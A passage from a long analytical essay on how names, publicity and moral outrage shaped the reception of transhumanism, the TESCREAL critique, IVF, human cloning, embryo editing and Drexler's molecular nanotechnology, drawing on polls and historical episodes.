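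It is unclear whether Fukuyama's attack hurt the movement. It brought attention from people who would otherwise never have read about transhumanism, and it gave Bostrom the chance to reply in *Foreign Policy*. Reason's *Transhumanism* defended the idea before Fukuyama's article was online. Discover's *The Most Dangerous Idea in the World* embraced the insult, arguing that enhancement was worth promoting precisely because it would "raze human nature itself", which was roughly Fukuyama's warning.

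Opponents found the phrase just as useful. Human Life International, a Catholic campaign group, put it in a headline, and Cook was still discussing it twelve years later in *Is transhumanism really the world's most dangerous idea?* (2016). Some of the harm may have fallen on people outside transhumanism. Harper complained in *The Ideological Axis of Evil* that people confused transhumanist ideas with nanoscience, which complicated that field's legal and ethical problems.

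Nobody seems to have compared membership, donations or research funding before and after the article. The name probably did not cause Fukuyama's hostility, since he had already published a book against human biotechnology in 2002. Leon Kass, the council's chairman, also opposed enhancement. But the name made it easier to condemn a dozen different technologies at once.

### The dispute over the name

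In a 2014 talk, de Grey explained why he avoided the word. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes founded, summarised the talk in *Demystifying visionary technology* (2014). De Grey argued that an "ism" presents its goals as something extraordinary that people should hold in awe. When people see a change as dramatic, they fear unforeseen side effects and getting their hopes up only to be disappointed by delays. This makes them ambivalent or hostile, which itself delays the technology. He wanted advocates to present each technology as a continuation of improvements that people already accept. In his own field, that meant explaining that treating ageing is preventive medicine for the diseases of old age.

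De Grey's own career counts somewhat against this, since his talk of living to 1,000 provoked specialists anyway. An extraordinary promise can put people off even when it isn't tied to a named movement.

Presenting every technology as a continuation of existing practice can also arouse suspicion. Fukuyama's mockery of the movement's press releases supports de Grey, but Fukuyama also thought small, reasonable-looking steps were part of the danger. Someone who agrees with him will hear "this is just preventive medicine" as an attempt to hide where the steps lead.

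The best case for keeping a movement comes from an interview with Sandberg, *Looking to the future of technology and human being* (Sandberg and Diéguez, 2020). He said that many technologies had disappointed transhumanists for social, economic or cultural reasons, not because the science was impossible. Funders of medical research, for example, concentrate on the diseases of ageing and neglect its causes. A cultural movement can take on such problems more easily than a laboratory can. It can also defend general principles that supporters of a single drug have little reason to argue for, such as the "morphological freedom" to change one's own body or leave it alone. The history of the Extropians also suggests that a common name helps scattered people find each other.

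Sandberg told Diéguez that the mass media like transhumanism partly because it is transgressive and provokes strong emotions, which makes for good entertainment "if not a rational debate". He doesn't take their interest as a sign of agreement. He also warned against projecting hopes and fears onto enhancement. Once people discuss it as something a society might really do, they can ask ordinary questions about taxes, privacy and safety reporting. This is fairly close to de Grey's advice, even though Sandberg defends the movement.

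Sandberg advised patience about growth. He told Hear This Idea that social movements, like new technologies, go through hype curves in which critics follow a rush of enthusiasm. Even a low growth rate changes a great deal if it continues for long enough, and he thought movements should try to win the next generation instead of this one. Bostrom had already seen attitudes shift somewhat by 2006. In a *Guardian* interview excerpted by Zeringue (2008), in *Nick Bostrom*, he recalled that people used to ask whether enhancement was science fiction but now asked whether it was right. Academic work on the subject may have helped, and a decade of progress in genetics presumably did too.

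Both sides could be right about different audiences. A student looking for like-minded people needs a name to search for, while a patient with failing eyesight only needs to hear about the treatment. But advocates can't keep these audiences apart, because journalists who report on the treatment can look up what its supporters have said elsewhere.

### What people say about enhancement

Opinion polls support part of de Grey's argument. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked about 10,000 US adults about computer chips implanted in the brain. 13% thought that widespread use of chips to help people think faster and more accurately would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. But 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured them for treating mental decline in old age. So the purpose of a device matters a lot, perhaps more than how strange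 it is. Opinion was evenly split on gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, with 30% on each side and the rest unsure.

Life extension does not poll especially well either. In 2013 Pew asked Americans about treatments that would let people live to 120 or beyond, and 56% said they would not want them, although 68% expected that most other people would.

Sandberg cited a 2008 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, who found that people were much less willing to enhance traits they considered central to themselves, such as empathy, than traits like alertness and memory. The researchers also tested advertising slogans. More people were interested in changing a central trait when the slogan said a drug would enable them to be themselves than when it said the drug would enhance them. This effect came from wording alone, and it fits de Grey's view that continuity reassures people.

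These questions all describe a technology or its use without naming transhumanism, so they can't show whether the word itself reduces support, or by how much. A pollster could test this by describing the same treatment to two random groups and mentioning transhumanism to only one, but no well-known survey seems to have done so.

### Zoltan Istvan's campaign

Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, founded the Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and ran for US president as its candidate. He toured the country in a bus painted to look like a coffin and promised to put science to work on ending death. IEEE Spectrum's *AI for President* (2016) noted that he had received more coverage than many third-party candidates. He told the magazine that his main aim was to popularise science and win more money for research, not to be elected.

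Istvan did very well at attracting coverage. *The New York Times Magazine* ran a 5,000-word feature. In a post that appears as Lifeboat Foundation's *600 Miles in a Coffin-Shaped Bus, Campaigning Against Death Itself* (2017), Istvan called the feature a strong testament to the movement's growing importance. *The New Yorker* also followed him for a day. Istvan (2016) pointed out that its article had over a million copies in print, though the article also reported that he was on track to appear on the ballot in zero states.

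The Green Papers' *2016 General Election* lists 95 votes for Istvan, all write-ins. This undercounts his support, because many states do not count write-in votes for candidates who haven't registered, and people who like a minor candidate often vote for a major one. The party's low donations are stronger evidence of weak support. In Motherboard's *Revolutionary Politics Are Necessary for Transhumanism to Succeed*, Istvan reported that it received about $150 a month. In 2020 he entered the Republican primary in New Hampshire and got 45 votes.

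Other transhumanists had objected well before the election. Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, published a petition against Istvan in *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy* (Cannon, 2015). He accused Istvan of presenting atheism as part of transhumanism, provoking needless hostility towards religion, and running the party without consulting anyone. Two of Istvan's advisers had resigned that week over how he worked. Cannon conceded that nobody had done a better job of promoting some transhumanist ideas under the name of transhumanism, but he compared this to how the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for its hateful pickets, had made a version of Christianity very well known. He said the spectacle had made his own work with religious audiences harder.

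Istvan replied that the petitioners had hoped for 1,000 signatures and then lowered the target to 100, which he took as evidence that most transhumanists did not oppose him. This is weak evidence, because people who ignore a petition may be indifferent, and some told Cannon they didn't want to give Istvan more attention. One observer in Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton?* knew of no transhumanist group besides Istvan's own party that had endorsed him. The observer also thought Istvan came across as down-to-earth and family-oriented, an achievement for someone from a movement that people had mocked as "weird, nerdy and creepy".

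Istvan argued that media coverage had helped transhumanism grow, citing Google searches and about a dozen similar parties abroad. The campaign probably raised awareness, but there is much less sign that it made people more inclined to support transhumanism, since few readers of the many articles sent money. Some of his language can't have helped with cautious readers. He wrote in Motherboard that political legitimacy sometimes comes from occupying buildings by force and even from "the smoking barrels of their guns".

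The campaign also exposed a weakness of a common name, since nobody can control who uses it. Cannon could disavow Istvan but could not stop him from speaking to millions as the transhumanist candidate. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because one member who was optimistic about publicity committed everyone who used the word to it.

### "TESCREAL"

In 2023 the name "transhumanism" became a problem for people who mostly didn't use it, when Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres began to popularise the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman machines will arrive fairly soon), cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism (an online community devoted to clearer thinking), effective altruism and longtermism (the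 view, which Torres once held, that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics).

Gebru and Torres made the full argument in a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They say these movements share members, institutions and a vision of technological utopia, and that the movements' values descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They think this vision explains much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In their view, the people who promise paradise from AGI and those who warn of extinction belong to the same project, and talk of "safety" helps its members avoid responsibility for the harm AI already does.

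Parts of the history are true. Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropian mailing list that claimed black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. Torres also points out that the founders of the AI company DeepMind attended or spoke at conferences in these circles. Sandberg responded to the criticism about eugenics in 2015 by arguing that leaving genetic choices to parents involves no state coercion and no single standard of perfection.

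In an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres said that longtermists know their vision of the future sounds crazy and so avoid stating their real goals in public. If outsiders agree, an AI-risk advocate looks eccentric for mentioning transhumanism in a speech, but dishonest for leaving it out to avoid distracting people. Sirius, who had edited a transhumanist magazine, objected that he had rarely encountered the idea of sacrificing living people for future ones at the time. Torres agreed that the emphasis had changed during the 2000s, and that transhumanists include democratic socialists and Mormons.

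The acronym TESCREAL spread quickly. Truthdig listed the *Financial Times* and *Business Insider* among the publications that had used or investigated it. The investor Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the most careful reply, Ozy Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Andreessen thinks delaying AI will lead to deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, wants AI research paused indefinitely, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. An outsider needs to know these shared assumptions to follow their argument. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them, although many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Whether AI might kill everyone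 within 30 years is also a factual question, which can't be answered by looking at the backgrounds of the people asking it.

Hughes has attacked the TESCREAL label from the left. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared the critique to a conspiracy theory, and they were still making the case in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Another reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces the critics' rhetoric to early twentieth-century theology. This reply has the same flaw as the argument it answers, since a claim's origins do not make it false.

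The critique may have lost AI-risk advocates some allies, but nobody appears to have measured how much support they have lost because of it. Brennan notes that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

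## Test-tube babies, cloning and edited embryos: outrage and gradual acceptance

Fukuyama feared that people would accept one reasonable-looking change to human beings after another. Reproductive medicine gives some idea of whether they do. Critics objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), human cloning and the editing of embryos' genes alike, saying that scientists were playing God and manufacturing children. IVF is now routine, hardly anyone approves of human cloning, and people still argue about edited embryos.

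### Edwards and Steptoe ask for money

In IVF, a doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilises them with sperm in a laboratory dish and places an embryo in her womb. The Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards reported in 1969 that he and his colleagues had fertilised human eggs this way. By then he was working with Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham who could reach the ovaries by keyhole surgery.

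Much of the reaction was hostile. The journalist Ronald Bailey cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Many scientists doubted the results. *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, an obituary, describes an eminent Cambridge professor who saw Edwards's photographs of embryos at a 1974 congress and declared that the embryos were all dead. In New York in 1973, a hospital's head of obstetrics took a couple's embryo out of the incubator to stop what he considered a dangerous experiment.

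In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), then Britain's main funder of medical research, for long-term support. It refused. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (Martin Johnson and colleagues, 2010) uses archives to show that the refusal was more complicated than the usual story of two mavericks facing a closed-minded establishment. The MRC had invited the two men to join its new clinical research centre, but they preferred a grant at Cambridge. That meant competing with every other applicant, and the referees thought Cambridge had poor clinical facilities for the work. The referees also cared more about limiting population growth than about infertility. Because they saw IVF as an experiment and not a treatment, they set a high bar for safety. They feared fatal abnormalities and wanted trials in other primates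 first.

Publicity counted against the applicants too. Edwards had deliberately started a public debate about the science and ethics of his work, and the referees strongly disapproved. Johnson said in Medical Xpress' *Why the MRC didn't fund research that led to the birth* (2010) that scientists still need public discussion to gain support, but that it may lower their standing among their peers. There were so many other objections to the application, though, that it might well have failed even without the publicity.

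### Louise Brown

The work continued with private money and at least 282 women volunteers, most of whom never had a baby from it. In April 1978 the press learned that one of them, Lesley Brown, was pregnant, and reporters besieged the hospital. Steptoe tried to regain control by auctioning exclusive access to the parents, and the *Daily Mail* won. *The ghostwriter and the test-tube baby* (Hopwood, 2025) reports that the sale further damaged the two men's reputations and that other researchers accused them of withholding information. Their full journal articles came out five months after their autobiography.

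Lesley Brown gave birth to a healthy girl, Louise, on 25 July 1978. *‘The men who made the breakthrough’* (Dow, 2017) examined 140 British newspaper articles from that year and found the coverage overwhelmingly positive. Reporters mentioned Frankenstein and *Brave New World* mainly to contrast them with Steptoe. They wrote about a couple who had wanted a child for years, and about a British success at a bad time for British industry.

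Gallup polled 2,684 Americans less than two weeks after the birth. Kiefer (2003) reports in *Gallup Brain* that 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. The question was rather leading, since it asked whether people opposed IVF as "not natural" or favoured it because it helped couples who could not otherwise have a child. But 53% said they would use it themselves if they needed to.

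People who expect the public to get used to designer babies often cite IVF as a turnaround in public opinion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* counters that the public approved from the start. The Center campaigns against designer babies, so it has a motive to say this, but the polls don't refute it. Harris and Gallup asked different questions, and someone can think a procedure is against God's will in the abstract and still want it for a daughter who can't conceive. The hostility of scientists and clergy before 1978 is much better documented than any hostility among ordinary people.

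### How IVF became ordinary

Gradual normalisation means that people grow more accepting of a technology as it arrives in small, familiar and visibly useful steps. IVF is the standard example, and at least three things seem to have helped it gain acceptance.

Healthy babies did the most to win acceptance for IVF, because a photograph of a normal baby eased the fear of monsters better than any table of results could. The MRC had refused to fund IVF for eight years, but became an enthusiastic supporter after seven pregnancies had produced two healthy babies. This was weak statistical evidence, since even if IVF had caused a serious defect in one baby in ten, there would have been about a four in five chance that the first two were both healthy.

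Sympathetic patients also helped, and the promoters thought about how to present them. Edwards's draft of the autobiography introduced Lesley Brown as one of "our other two patients". The publisher had paid £60,000 for the book and needed a bestseller, so it hired the poet and physician Dannie Abse to rewrite it. Abse introduced Brown with a scene and some dialogue before describing her treatment, and made relieving infertility look like the authors' lifelong quest. Hopwood thinks the result promoted IVF more effectively than the drafts. But the book appeared in 1980, so it can't explain the favourable opinion of 1978.

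Britain then created a regulator. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that a statutory body should license clinics and research, and that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. In 1985 members of parliament voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups responded by introducing politicians to families with inherited diseases. In April 1990, a few days after London doctors reported pregnancies from embryos they had tested for such diseases, the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year set up the licensing authority, which gave uneasy politicians an alternative to a ban.

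The United States never created a comparable authority. The federal government withheld research money, but private clinics expanded anyway. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported in 2024 that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable. A regulator therefore can't be essential to public acceptance, although it may have saved embryo research in Britain. Acceptance of IVF hasn't spread to everything it involves, since only 49% thought destroying frozen embryos was acceptable.

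### Dolly and the case for repugnance

Dolly the sheep became famous in February 1997. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Scotland had taken the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and implanted the resulting embryo in another ewe. They got one live lamb from 277 such eggs.

Intellectuals were arguing about human cloning long before anyone could clone a mammal. The Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning* traces the debate to the early 1970s, when James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and Leon Kass wrote against cloning, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in favour. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, the public agreed with Kass. In a 1997 poll preserved by the Center for Genetics and Society, 74% of Americans said that human cloning was against God's will, and only 7% said they would clone themselves.

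Kass made the best-known case for a ban in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1997). His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Most people recoil from human cloning. They are disgusted at the thought of a woman bearing her own genetic twin, or of parents replacing a dead child with a copy.
2. Revulsion is not an argument, and people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them.
3. In crucial cases, though, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". Nobody can fully explain what is so horrible about eating human flesh, or about incest between a father and a consenting daughter, and nobody thinks this makes the horror suspect.
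4. Cloning is one of these cases, because it violates something people rightly value about sex, birth and family.
5. Reason can explain part of the feeling. Cloning would be an experiment on a child who can't consent. The child would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes, and the parents would be making a child to a design instead of accepting whoever came.
6. Legislators should therefore ban cloning, and do it before people grow used to the idea.

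Kass worried that this case was becoming harder to make, and quoted Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything—the beast!" Defenders of new technology also expected the public to get used to it, but unlike Kass, they welcomed this.

Step 3 has some merit. Clever people can rationalise terrible acts, and scientists with careers at stake have a motive to do it, so a stubborn feeling that something is wrong can be a useful check. Philosophers who dislike Kass's conclusion also rely on intuitions. According to a post at Econlib (2009), moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases, which is close to where Kass starts.

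Step 4 is weak because Kass provides no reliable way to tell wise repugnance from mere unfamiliarity. People have also felt disgust at interracial marriage and at dissecting corpses. Kass himself condemned IVF on similar grounds in the early 1970s, but by 1979 he had largely dropped his objection to its use by married couples. He could rely on the reasons in step 5 instead, but then the repugnance adds little to the argument. His point about experimenting on a child was very strong in 1997, when 277 eggs had produced only one lamb, but it would lose force if cloning became safe.

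### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect intuitions biased in favour of whatever already exists. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who considers both changes bad must believe that the present level is the best available, or very near it. Very few of the possible levels can be optimal in this way, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were already at one of them, so the objector needs to explain why it is.

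A further version deals with the objection that change itself is costly or risky. In it, a chemical in the water supply is going to lower everyone's intelligence, so doctors give people a permanent gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Few people would want to damage their brains to get back to the old level. If people wouldn't do that, it is hard to see why the old level deserved protection.

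Bostrom and Ord accept that objectors can sometimes pass the test, in a passage that LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes. Evolution may have struck a balance that we don't understand, for example, or a change may carry risks that outweigh the gain. The test also works only on things that vary in amount. Cloning is a new way of having a child and can't be raised or lowered by degrees, so the test doesn't weaken Kass's argument much. It applies better to objections to companies that offer parents a cleverer baby.

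### Did the outrage over cloning come too early?

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. It never produced the child or a DNA test. A few doctors made similar claims, also without proof. In early January 2003, Gallup found that 86% of Americans wanted cloning that results in a birth to be illegal. The claims probably changed few minds, because so few people supported cloning to begin with. In May 2002, 7% of Americans found human cloning morally acceptable, and 8% did a year later.

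Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have also banned it. Kass urged Congress to pass a ban, and in 2001 the House of Representatives voted for one that would also have stopped scientists from cloning embryos for medical research. The Senate never agreed, and the United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although several states ban it.

The relevant experts agreed with the public's condemnation of human cloning, although it can look like premature moral outrage because it hardened before anybody could clone a person. Wilmut, for example, thought attempts to clone people would be dangerous and irresponsible. Many cloned animals die early or have serious defects, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the Dolly method until 2018. A ban also did very little harm to would-be parents, because almost all of them could have children in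 other ways. Medical researchers had the best complaint, because their cloned embryos were never meant to become babies.

So the outrage seems to have mostly served its proper purpose. It is unclear whether it would still be justified if cloning were safe, but few people are reconsidering it. Acceptance of human cloning peaked at 16% in 2018 and was 9% in May 2026, barely above where it began a quarter of a century earlier.

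### He Jiankui's announcement

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to edit an embryo's genes, and any change would pass to that person's descendants. Experts discussed this early, some with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering in mind. An international summit in Washington concluded in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use. The public was more open to some uses. A July 2018 Pew poll, reported in Science News' *Most Americans think it’s OK to tweak a baby’s genes*, found that a majority supported editing to prevent disease, but only 19% approved of it to make a baby more intelligent.

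By then the Chinese scientist He Jiankui was secretly working to create the first gene-edited babies and preparing a campaign to present them. He hired an American public relations adviser, gave the Associated Press early access, recorded videos for YouTube and co-wrote a set of ethical principles for a journal. On 25 November 2018, shortly before another summit, in Hong Kong, *MIT Technology Review* found his trial in a register and published the story, and he released the videos. In one he introduced twin girls called Lulu and Nana, said that their parents needed help, and compared the coming criticism to the panic over Louise Brown. He also called for a ban on editing for intelligence or eye colour.

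He had copied the presentation of IVF quite closely, with healthy babies, grateful parents and a modest medical purpose, but scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The twins' father had HIV, and the edit was supposed to make them resistant to it. Doctors can already prevent infection from the father at conception by washing the sperm, so the edit exposed the girls to risk for little benefit. Nobody could check that they were healthy, either. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that the experiment had led to three "healthy, beautiful babies", but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated them.

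In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a temporary worldwide moratorium on making edited babies. In May 2025, three organisations in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members sell or study treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, and presumably did not want another scandal. Such treatments have still done well, and American regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. The backlash therefore seems to have been mostly limited to embryo editing.

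Safety is still a serious problem. CRISPR often edits some cells and misses others, and a clinic can remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that an embryo can therefore pass the test and carry faulty edits in other cells. Newer tools make fewer mistakes, but researchers have not tested them extensively in human embryos.

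### What the companies advertise

Several American companies now want to edit embryos, even though a rider that Congress attaches to spending bills each year prevents regulators from considering such trials. Cathy Tie, who was briefly married to He Jiankui, told NPR (*The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*, 2025) that her company would work "in the light" and go no further than preventing disease. She named it Manhattan Project, after the programme that built the atomic bomb, a strange choice for a business that needed public trust. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then launched Origin Genomics. In September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the new company hoped to show that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks. Preventive, whose investors include the cryptocurrency billionaire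 Brian Armstrong, also describes its work in terms of disease.

The medical case for editing embryos is narrow, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass the disorder to every embryo. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, put his conclusion on a slide at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley: "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Attendees had agreed not to identify the speakers, but the organisers later put videos from the meeting on YouTube, so anyone who hears a company promise to stop at disease can now look up what other people in the field expect.

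Bootstrap Bio is more direct, and treats gradual normalisation as a business goal. It asks on its website why only the smart should have "access to smart genes", and says it wants genetic technology to become "as ubiquitous (and unremarkable) as eyeglasses".

Companies that sell embryo selection advertise even more boldly, because their product is already legal in the United States. They read the DNA of a couple's IVF embryos without editing it, add up the small effects of many genetic variants, and give each embryo a score for a disease or a trait. Edwards and Steptoe listed testing embryos for inherited disorders among their aims in 1971, so this too has grown out of IVF by small steps. Nucleus Genomics uses the slogan "Have your best baby". CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reported in December that the company screens for about 2,000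 hereditary diseases and offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence.

Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports the company's claim that two embryos from one couple can differ by 14 IQ points. Even if the scores were accurate, the couple should expect a smaller gain, because without the test they would usually have had an embryo between the extremes. Philip Ball (2026) titled his article *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that professional bodies have called the sales pitch premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

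The bold advertising may both bring customers and make a law against the product more likely, but it's too early to know. Companies that only want to screen for disease have the most to lose, because a restriction provoked by intelligence scores could easily cover disease screening too.

### Why the three fared differently

| | IVF | Human cloning | Embryo editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible benefit | A child for an infertile couple | Almost none | Little for the first babies, and a few rare cases since |
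| Safety when it became news | Uncertain, then a healthy baby | One lamb from 277 eggs | Known errors, and babies nobody could examine |
| Timing of the condemnation | Years before the first birth | Before anyone could clone a person | Warnings first, then outrage at the births |
| Who spoke first | The researchers, early and often | Animal scientists who opposed human use, then fringe groups | A scientist who had worked in secret |

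Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the difference in benefit seems the best candidate. All three technologies faced condemnation in advance, so early outrage alone can't have decided the outcome. The difference in safety is less clear than people remember, because Edwards and Steptoe also went ahead against expert advice, and their reputations would be very different if Louise Brown had been seriously ill. They had argued for their work in public for nearly a decade, so critics could object before the birth, whereas He Jiankui told the public only after the twins were born. But telling people earlier would not have spared him the backlash, because he had no good answer when they asked why the twins needed editing.

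Using IVF to predict the future of edited embryos also risks survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. If twenty technologies provoked moral outrage, and five became ordinary while fifteen disappeared, people asked for examples would remember the five and conclude that outrage always fades. IVF, vaccination and heart transplants are the kind of examples they would remember. Cloning is a counterexample because it stayed famous without becoming acceptable. Respectable people also accepted some practices too easily, such as the forced sterilisation of people whom doctors considered unfit, and more outrage at the start would have prevented a great deal of harm.

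The bias can also hide the damage that outrage does. If nobody had replaced the funding that the MRC refused, IVF would have come later, and the people it would have helped in the meantime would be missing from any count of the harm done by the refusal.

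## Molecular nanotechnology: popular fame and rejection by chemists

Edwards and Steptoe answered many of their critics with the birth of a healthy baby, but the American engineer Eric Drexler became famous in the 1980s for proposing machines that nobody had built or knew how to build. He called his subject "nanotechnology". Within twenty years governments were spending billions of dollars on research under that name, and many of the scientists who received the money did not want to be associated with him.

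### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random until enough of them react in the right way. Drexler wanted machines that would hold one reactive molecule against another at a chosen spot, so that a bond formed only there. He called these machines assemblers. By repeating this step a vast number of times, assemblers could build a product molecule by molecule to an exact design.

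Such machines would be very productive, because small parts can move quickly. Shrinking a factory's moving parts by a factor of a million would let them cycle about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery would make about a million times as much. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become about 69 billion. With enough raw material, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

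Drexler published the idea in a scientific journal in 1981, suggesting that chemists could start by designing proteins to serve as machine parts. He then wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for general readers, promising clean manufacturing, machines that repair human cells, and settlements in space. He did not publish his detailed technical case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992.

The historian McCray's *California Dreamin'* describes how Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology. Both had belonged to a society that campaigned for space colonies, and a colleague said they wanted Foresight to be less of a mass movement than that society. Early donors included the software entrepreneurs John Walker and Mitch Kapor, and many programmers gave smaller sums. Peterson said this was because programmers knew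 how much they could do by controlling bits and loved the idea of controlling atoms. *Time*, *Fortune* and *The Economist* ran favourable coverage.

Drexler had won over an influential group of technical people, but few of them were chemists. *Nanosystems* won a publishers' award for the best book in computer science. By the early 1990s, other scientists both praised and scorned him. McCray thinks the publicity made him controversial, and that his lack of conventional laboratory research contributed.

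### How the word came to mean materials science

Other researchers were learning to work at very small scales without assemblers. Two physicists at IBM won a share of the 1986 Nobel Prize for a microscope that could image single atoms, and in 1990 their colleagues in California reported using such a microscope to spell "IBM" with xenon atoms. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal research on matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. According to McCray, its planners largely ignored Drexler. Annual funding rose from $255 million in 1999 to $774 million in 2003. By then, products on sale included stain-resistant fabrics and self-cleaning windows.

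Better-funded people took over Drexler's term "nanotechnology" and then found him embarrassing. He started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. Transhumanists had the opposite problem, since they couldn't stop an embarrassing candidate from using their name.

Drexler probably helped to create the interest from which they benefited. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, became one of the leading advocates of federal funding. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him in nanotechnology. In early 2004, the magazine The New Atlantis argued that politicians were paying for Drexler's revolution, not for ordinary products such as better trousers, and quoted a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication".

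That probably exaggerates his influence on the budget. Clinton did mention arranging atoms one by one in his speech, but he credited the idea to the physicist Richard Feynman, who had talked about it in 1959. Clinton's examples were strong, light materials, dense data storage and the early detection of cancer, which would have appealed to Congress even if nobody had proposed assemblers.

### Grey goo

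*Engines of Creation* also had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", in which Drexler warned that tough, self-copying machines could outcompete bacteria, spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. He called this the "gray goo problem". He thought the technology was inevitable and wanted people to prepare for its dangers as well as its benefits.

The phrase became much better known after the NNI began. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted Drexler's warning and argued that scientists should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because its products might copy themselves out of control. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. In April 2003 British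 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and their stories mentioned grey goo.

That September, in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation told senators that Crichton, the prince and Joy had all raised fears of grey goo. But in 2004 Charles wrote in a newspaper that he had never used the expression, and that robots devouring the planet belonged in science fiction. He had been thinking of ordinary risks to health and the environment. By the time his concern about safety testing reached legislators, it had become a warning about the end of the world, an extreme case of the loss of detail that Vaughan described.

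The alarm put funded scientists in an awkward position, because someone making stronger plastics had no plans to build a self-copying machine but was asking for public money under the same name as people who did. If these scientists had called assemblers possible but distant, they would have had to discuss safeguards for them. It was simpler to say that such machines could never exist. Smalley's technical objections may have been sincere, but they also helped scientists avoid that discussion. He dismissed the danger as a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" and urged that the NNI go forward.

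### The study that changed its subject

The House of Representatives debated its nanotechnology bill for almost three hours in May 2003. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2003) reported that support for the technology was almost universal and that the debate centred on its possible effects on society. House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) reproduces the bill, which called for an outside study of molecular manufacturing. Those conducting the study would try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, estimate how long it would take and recommend a research agenda.

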